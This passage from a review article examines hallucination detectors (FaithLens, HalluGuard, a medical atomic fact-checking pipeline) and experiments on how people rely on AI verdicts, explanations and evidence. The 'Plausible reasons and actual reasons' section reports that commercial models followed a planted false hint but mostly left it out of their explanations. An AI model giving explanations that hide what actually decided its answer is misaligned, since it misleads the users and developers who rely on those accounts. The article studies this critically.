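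The reasoning FaithLens writes before its explanation improves its labels more than the explanation does. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained to write both scored 82.6 macro-F1, compared with 81.2 for one trained to write only reasoning and 75.8 for one trained to write only explanations. But the raw reasoning makes a worse explanation. GPT-4.1 rated it 75.5, compared with 90.4 for the explanations.

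Writing this text makes FaithLens slower than a label-only classifier of the same size, but FaithLens still costs much less to run than the general models.

GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations above GPT-4o's (84.1) and below GPT-5.2's (94.4). Three students also compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 examples, ten from each dataset, and the majority decided each result.

| Quality | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
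|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

FaithLens's explanations contained more detail, but GPT-4o's were a little easier to read. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the claim is that two American laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, prohibit deceptive advertising, but the document covers only the FTC Act. OpenAI's o1 pointed this out in two sentences. FaithLens also listed several other laws in the document to show that the Lanham Act was not among them. Si and colleagues prefer the longer explanation, but a lawyer with 20 flagged claims to check might well prefer the shorter one.

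### HalluGuard: learning from good and bad justifications

FaithLens learns mainly from good explanations and rewards. HalluGuard, built by Bergeron and colleagues, learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. It has 4 billion parameters, half as many as FaithLens, and is meant for companies that want to run a detector on their own computers.

Bergeron and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite web pages in various styles, such as reports and dialogues. The model then wrote one claim for each of the 86,024 documents. Half of the claims were supported and half were hallucinated. Qwen3-32B and a Qwen3 model about 50 times smaller each judged every claim and wrote a justification. The researchers treated the large model's response as the better one.

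HalluGuard was trained on pairs of responses, each including one from a large model. The researchers removed the pairs in which the large model's label differed from the intended one. Two other models then compared the responses in each remaining pair without being told which model wrote which, and the researchers kept only the pairs where both preferred the large model's response. This left 75,360 pairs. Training increased the probability of the preferred responses, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected ones.

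To check the assumption behind the pairs, two language experts compared the responses in 100 of them. They agreed on 75, and preferred the large model's response in 71 of those. This supports the choice of training data, but the experts did not judge HalluGuard's own justifications.

GPT-4o graded those justifications on RAGTruth, with three of its measures on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency |
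|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.41 | 4.29 | 4.47 |
| HalluGuard | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Smallest Qwen3 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

After training, HalluGuard's justifications were by this measure about as good as those of a model eight times its size. Training improved accuracy less, raising average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%.

Turning off HalluGuard's reasoning lowered balanced accuracy to 67.6%, with a particularly large drop on RAGTruth. Leaving out the last filter, in which two models had to agree, lowered it by only 0.4 points. When Bergeron and colleagues trained the model to imitate the better responses without contrasting them with the worse ones, balanced accuracy fell to 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing. They attribute this to the missing comparison, but they also counted any badly formatted response as an error, so formatting may explain part of the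 drop.

### Checking and correcting medical answers

A correction goes further than a justification because it changes what the doctor reads. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested this with a system developed in Munich for questions about cancer. GPT-4o carries out each step:

1. It answers the question using seven passages from medical guidelines.
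2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. It checks each fact against seven newly retrieved passages and labels it true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

The system also uses the question as evidence. Otherwise, it would flag a patient's age or earlier treatment as false because no guideline mentions that patient.

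For the stroke reply, step 3 should find the guideline's sentence and label the claim about everyone over 65 false. Step 4 would replace that claim with something like the correction in the first table, and the system would link the new statement to the passage.

Vladika and colleagues chose their prompts using 50 questions about prostate cancer. They then tested the system on 60 new questions about prostate and breast cancer, 40 real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists decide on treatment), and 65 neurology questions from another study. People with medical training judged the labels and the rewritten answers.

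| | Prostate (used to choose prompts) | New cancer questions | Tumour-board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Wrong facts missed | 22% | 53% | 54% | 48% |
| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The system missed about half the wrong facts on every set except the one used to choose its prompts. "Wrong" here includes facts with missing information or context. Of the hallucinations alone, the system caught 38% on the new cancer questions and 25% on the tumour-board cases. Both percentages are very uncertain because each set contained only about ten hallucinations or fewer. The abstract's 80% detection rate comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the prostate questions. GPT-4o caught 50% on the same questions.

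The tumour-board result is the most encouraging because the cases were real and half the answers improved. But one medically trained scientist, with a supervisor, judged those answers, while four doctors independently judged the answers to the new cancer questions. In the tumour-board cases, rewriting also turned 17% of the correct facts that the system had flagged into false ones.

The links to the guidelines are useful but sometimes point to the wrong passage. In a test on the new cancer questions, GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first for 75% of facts and among the top three for 91.9%. Showing doctors the top three passages would usually include the correct one, but would give them more to read.

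It's also unclear how much of the improvement depends on checking facts against guidelines. Vladika and colleagues compared the system with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. On a benchmark of medical cases, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, but self-refine raised it to 28.3. For a small Llama model, fact-checking raised the score from 20.2 to 24.6, and self-refine raised it only to 21.0. The two methods had similar effects on recent Gemini models. Self-refine may be the better way to improve some answers, but it doesn't show the doctor which passage supports each fact.

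Fact-checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. An application could save tokens by skipping the final rewrite and showing the doctor the original statement, the proposed correction and the retrieved passage together. The doctor could then reject a bad correction, which is much harder when the system replaces the text without showing the change.

### What the explanation tests leave out

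GPT-4.1 graded FaithLens's explanations only when the verdict was correct, so the scores don't cover its explanations of wrong verdicts. The systems are also scored on somewhat different claims, because each system judged different claims correctly. Bergeron and colleagues report average scores for HalluGuard's justifications without separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

HalluGuard writes a justification for every verdict, including the wrong ones. On RAGTruth, it caught 984 hallucinated claims and missed 282. It also flagged 1,396 claims that the annotators had considered sound, so about 59% of its flags were false alarms according to the labels. Some of those 1,396 flags were probably right, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations. But users would still read many fluent arguments for rejecting sound claims.

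An explanation could do more harm when a detector has missed a hallucination. Suppose it passed the guideline claim with this justification: "The guideline addresses the use of the drug in patients over 65 and describes it as an option." This is true, and a hurried doctor might accept it, but it leaves out the restriction to atrial fibrillation and doesn't mention that an option is weaker than a recommendation.

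GPT-4.1 and the students judged whether explanations were clear, useful and detailed. None of the criteria directly covered whether an explanation described the document correctly, so a detailed explanation with an invented quotation could score well unless the grader chose to check the quotation.

Si and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5 mini, but it used the same criteria as GPT-4.1, so changing the grader doesn't remove this problem. FaithLens's average stayed at 90.4, while GPT-4.1's readability score fell from 99.8 to 95.3. Si and colleagues took the drop as a sign that GPT-4.1 had favoured its own writing. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by slightly more, so GPT-5 mini may just have been a stricter grader.

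A better test would include wrong verdicts, and people would check every statement about the document. They would also record whether the explanation identifies the actual fault. For the guideline claim, an explanation that listed only the age limit as a fault would fail, even if the label was right and the writing was clear.

### Plausible reasons and actual reasons

An explanation can describe the document correctly without giving the real reason for the verdict. For example, a detector might reject the guideline claim because the word "everyone" often appears in hallucinated sentences, and then write a sound justification about atrial fibrillation. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes how the detector reached its verdict, which is a different meaning from a claim's faithfulness to a document.

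*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this gap in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models that have since been superseded. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams and explained their answers. The researchers then changed the questions to see what affected the answers.

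In the clearest test, they added a false hint naming one of the wrong options as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the option in the false hint | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points |

The hint clearly changed the answers, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases, though it followed the hint about as often as the others did. Most of the explanations therefore omitted what had decided the answer.

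A second test is harder to interpret. The models gave up to five reasons for each answer, each with a short quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer, which suggests that many of the stated reasons were unnecessary. But a medical question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use a symptom and still reach the same answer without it.

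Afolabi and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that removing a reason improved answers more often than it harmed them. Overall accuracy fell by between 1 and 5 points when they removed reasons. They compared the share of wrong answers that this corrected with the share of right answers it spoiled, but the models had initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so there were far more right answers to spoil.

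In a third test, the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B. This had little effect on the models' answers, so there was little hidden influence for the explanations to leave out. The problem therefore depends on the kind of influence, and the hint was unusually direct. Developers also partly train these models to follow users' hints.

Measuring this gap requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes, because the text of an explanation doesn't provide enough information. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead scored a very small model's explanations on features such as shared keywords and words like "because", which an invented explanation could easily contain.

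Afolabi and colleagues tested question-answering models, but some detectors also give their models hints. In RT4CHART, the final check receives the claim's earlier label and the section that seemed to support or contradict the claim. If that label is wrong, the model might follow it and look for sentences to justify it. Developers could test this by giving the final check wrong labels and counting how often it repeats them.

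Researchers could test a detector's explanation by editing the evidence. Suppose a detector rejects the claim that a guideline recommends a treatment for everyone over 65, citing the guideline's phrase "may be considered". Changing that phrase to "is recommended", and the patient group to everyone over 65, should reverse the verdict, while changing an unrelated sentence should have no effect. If the detector still rejects the claim after the relevant change, its explanation was not the real reason, or at least not the only one.

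FaithLens's training doesn't include a test of this kind. Its explanation reward shows that another model can reach the right label using the explanation, but not that FaithLens used the same reasons. The label might depend mainly on the reasoning that comes first, and removing that reasoning from training lowered accuracy considerably.

Readers differ in how much they need an explanation to give the actual cause of the verdict. A doctor mainly needs a reason that is correct and easy to check against the relevant guideline, even if the detector reached its verdict in another way. The detector's developers need the actual cause, because when they investigate why it passed a dangerous claim, a plausible but invented reason could lead them to fix the wrong part of the system.

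## How people use verdicts, explanations and evidence

A detector whose output is shown to a doctor is useful only if it improves the doctor's decisions. Two kinds of mistake can prevent this: overreliance, which is accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. A display that reduces one often increases the other, so an experiment has to measure both.

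### Referring doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments at Google DeepMind in which people and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

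The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted passages word for word, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall judgment. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common judgment. They then calculated

confidence = (runs that gave the most common judgment) / (all usable runs).

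A sentence had about 33 usable runs on average. If 20 of the 33 judged it accurate, the confidence would be 0.61.

The human judges were online workers who had passed a general screening but had no particular skill in checking facts. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, much less often than the AI. However, the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, while a majority vote of the workers was right on 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to the workers therefore gave better results than using either the AI or the workers alone.

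| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with 280 sentences referred to people | 89.3% |
| AI, with 280 sentences referred to people who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. The results in the last two rows also depend on several people judging each sentence. In the experiment that reached 91.3%, individual workers were right on 75.1% of the referred sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. With one reviewer per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%. A hospital that sends each doubtful claim to a single doctor can expect this smaller gain, unless the doctor is much better at the task than the workers were.

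Referral also doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes with confidence. The AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person saw, and these mistakes made up roughly three-quarters of the errors remaining in the best result.

### Nine ways to help the reviewers

Jain and colleagues divided another set of workers into ten groups of about 72 to find out what reviewers should see. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the passages it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its judgments and its confidence. One of these nine groups saw a "debate" made up of two full checks, one for and one against the sentence being accurate.

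The table shows how each display changed accuracy on the 280 referred sentences, compared with no help. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What the workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, without judgments | Better | No clear change |
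| Overall judgment only | Better | No clear change |
| Overall judgment and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with evidence clearly raised accuracy across all the referred sentences. The figures for three of the groups show why.

| What the workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All referred sentences |
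|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI's reasoning and judgments helped workers most when the AI was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that the workers gained little overall. Evidence helped less when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI could find good passages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

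Workers who saw reasoning and judgments did much worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, even though Jain and colleagues warned them on every display that the information could be misleading and instructed them to be critical of it. This was also true of workers offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. Workers took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without any.

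### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Referral still helped, but the AI's output no longer did.

| Help given on the referred sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
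| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 88.9% |

The fullest display was harmful. On the referred sentences, individual accuracy was 74.1% without help and 70.0% with everything shown.

These results also cast some doubt on the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, some of which may have come from practice. The unaided workers who produced the first figure were new to the study, while the experiment that produced the second was open to previous participants. The comparison of ten groups is better evidence that showing passages helps, because those groups worked at the same time and had no members in common.

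A doctor who uses the guideline every week may be more like the practised workers than the new ones. If so, the passage might save the doctor a search without making the decision more accurate.

### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Copenhagen experiment that tested explanations when the evidence was always available. The 208 online participants each saw eight claims, with an AI verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design. Participants could open two evidence passages on the same page and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

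One group received no explanation, a second group read why the AI had reached its verdict, and a third group read which parts of the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

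The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People who received explanations opened less of the evidence, and this difference was much larger.

Some participants who read less of the evidence may have learned enough from the explanations, which quoted the passages. Others noticed a flaw in the AI's logic when they read an explanation. But explanations would be harder to check against long documents, and Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could then be very persuasive.

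This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result that reasoning and judgments increased overreliance. But all three Copenhagen groups saw the verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with evidence alone, or whether the evidence protected them from wrong verdicts. Copenhagen participants could also choose more research instead of committing to an answer, an option the DeepMind workers were asked to avoid.

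In an early trial of the Copenhagen task, Warren and colleagues asked people only whether a claim was true. People tended to read the passages and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to the AI. This suggests that someone with two short, relevant passages may not need a verdict.

People seem much more likely to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In the Copenhagen experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, while Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the pages that 199 people visited while answering questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Only about 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools came from the chatbot's links.

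Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on the answer itself. Some people checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Similarly, Warren and colleagues found that people with more trust in the AI relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. The people most likely to accept a mistake may therefore be the least likely to use evidence when it is optional.

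### More trust among clinicians

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with 356 clinicians, of claim-by-claim checks on AI advice about cancer treatment. The checks raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust in the advice from 26.9% to 66.5%.

This is a large effect on trust, but it doesn't show that clinicians made more correct decisions. Suppose they judged 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and trusted about 66. Those 66 might all have been right, but if the checks made every recommendation equally convincing, about 13 of them would have been wrong.

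Several of the researchers also worked on the Munich oncology system that Vladika and colleagues tested. That system missed about half the wrong facts in new questions. Trusting checks of that quality more would be good only if clinicians could still recognise the mistakes the checks missed.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured skin specialists' decisions as well as their reliance. The study asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a RAG system for dermatology, with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

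Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA or with only a guideline.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. They used two measures:

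- Adoption is the share of cases in which a physician who was initially wrong switched to CORA's correct answer.
- Resistance is the share in which a physician who was initially right kept that answer when CORA was wrong.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adoption | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

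When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had committed to their answers before seeing CORA's, but this was not enough to stop them from switching.

These results don't prove that the citations caused the change. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded might have read the passages more generously. The resistance figures also rest on only 48 decisions. An experiment that randomly assigned physicians good citations, irrelevant citations or none would show the effect of citations more clearly.

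Still, the explanation is plausible. Dey and Collomosse examined the evidence that models quoted and found that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without supporting the answer. In the stroke example, a doctor might see the guideline's sentence about patients over 65 and accept the recommendation without noticing that it applies only to patients with atrial fibrillation.

### Why the studies disagree

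The studies differ in how often the system was wrong, which can change which display comes out ahead. If the AI is right for a share a of the cases, a reviewer's overall accuracy is

accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

With the DeepMind figures, if a is the share of sentences the AI judges correctly, workers' accuracy in percent is 79.3a + 64(1 − a) with evidence alone and 86a + 45(1 − a) with the AI's reasoning and judgments also displayed. The two are equal when a is about 74%. The AI was right on 60.5% of the referred sentences, so workers were more accurate with evidence alone. If it had been right on 90% and the workers had reacted in the same way, they would have been more accurate with the fuller display, at 82% against 78%. Simply accepting the AI's judgment would have been more accurate still, at 90%.

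CORA answered about seven in eight questions correctly, so physicians also usually benefited from adopting its answers. Their average accuracy rose even though they often accepted its mistakes.

A hallucination detector can be reliable for one verdict but not the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, only 22% of the detector's flags were right, while 99% of the claims it passed were sound. A display that persuades doctors to accept the detector's verdicts would therefore usually help them with passed claims but mislead them about flagged ones.

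Another difference is whether users had evidence to check the AI's advice against. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants whether examples of praise for students followed good teaching practice. GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The participants had the text and some guidelines, but no documents they could use to settle the question. The table shows how often they decided wrongly when the AI was wrong.

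| What they saw | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlighted words and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Even a label without reasons misled people. Written reasoning increased their overreliance further, while highlighting had no significant effect on it. Neither significantly improved people's accuracy compared with the label alone, and both took them more time.

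These results weaken the case for both label-only detectors and written explanations. Readers can still rely too much on a persuasive verdict that comes without reasons, and if they have no practical way to check it, they can only decide whether to trust it.

Experience sometimes protects people from bad advice. The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the online participants, but they also rejected more correct advice and were less accurate overall. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which fluent explanations of wrong AI advice cut accuracy by about 21%. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students were more likely to follow the bad advice.

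Other studies show this protection is unreliable. Of the 46 physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, 20 had at least ten years of experience after specialist training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors had lower diagnostic scores than those offered error-free advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that expert or trained doctors will catch a detector's mistakes.

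### What to show first

The safest way to start presenting a flagged claim is to show it beside the most relevant passage, with the document's name and date and enough surrounding text to show any conditions that apply. Warren and colleagues left out source names, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, such as whether a passage contained statistics. Checking for statistics doesn't show whether the figures are correct.

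For the guideline claim, the doctor would see "guidelines recommend it for everyone over 65" next to the guideline's sentence about patients with atrial fibrillation. The display could prompt the doctor to judge whether the two agree, and show the detector's verdict ("contradicted") and explanation only after the doctor answers or asks for them.

The display should also show the calculation behind the 30% figure. The calculation uses only numbers in the report, unlike a paragraph arguing that the claim is sound, so the doctor can check it in seconds.

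Confidence scores are more useful for deciding which claims to refer to a human reviewer than for persuading that reviewer. In the DeepMind experiments, people clearly relied too much on judgments shown with a confidence score. Copenhagen participants were more cautious when the AI was less certain, using 46.5% of its verdicts compared with 62.6% when it was more certain. But Warren and colleagues had made low-certainty verdicts right as often as high-certainty ones, so the extra caution had no benefit in that test. A calibrated score would be a better guide, but people would still have to use it well.

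The display could link each claim that passes to its passage, but it should not add a green tick or the word "supported", because the doctor might take the detector's approval as proof. Leaving out the label loses some of the benefit of correct verdicts, but a mistaken tick on the guideline claim could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have questioned it.

None of these studies tested this exact arrangement with doctors. Showing only suspicious claims also can't completely hide the detector's verdict, because doctors will learn that every claim they see was flagged. Adding a few randomly chosen claims that passed would make the verdict less obvious. This would take more of the doctor's time, but it would also provide a sample for finding errors the detector missed.

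### What to measure after deployment

A hospital needs to check the claims that its detector passes as well as those it flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that a detector had accepted after checking them against European Society of Cardiology guidelines. The expert, who didn't see the detector's verdicts, found five errors. One claim presented a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, the strongest class.

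A second AI judge had also checked the claims. Of the 11 accepted claims it disputed, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the other 89 in the sample (2.2%). Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful reason to refer a claim to a person, though the sample was small.

Reviewing only the disputed claims would leave most errors in place. The estimated error rate for all accepted claims was 3.2%, which implies that about 4% of them were disputed and that this 4% contained about a third of the errors. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of undisputed claims and weight each group's results by its size.

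To measure reliance, the hospital has to record the doctor's answer before seeing the verdict, the doctor's decision afterwards and the correct answer. It can then calculate adoption and resistance separately, as Chanda and colleagues did. Average accuracy could rise even as resistance fell, leaving doctors less likely to catch the detector's remaining mistakes.

Measuring resistance takes many decisions. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was right and the system wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. At that rate, the hospital would need about 1,500 decisions to collect 100 such cases. Simulated patients with planted errors would provide them faster and without risk to anyone, although doctors may be more careful in a test than on a busy ward.

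The hospital can also record how often doctors open the evidence and how long each review takes. These figures are easy to collect, but opening a passage doesn't show that the doctor read it, and a fast review may be efficient or careless. Similarly, surveys can measure doctors' trust but not whether it is justified. If trust rises while doctors open less evidence, the hospital should check whether they are also accepting more wrong verdicts.

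It should repeat these measurements as doctors gain experience, comparing the current display with a simpler one and with no help. The DeepMind workers needed less help after practice. The fullest display at first made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but later made them less accurate than when they worked alone.
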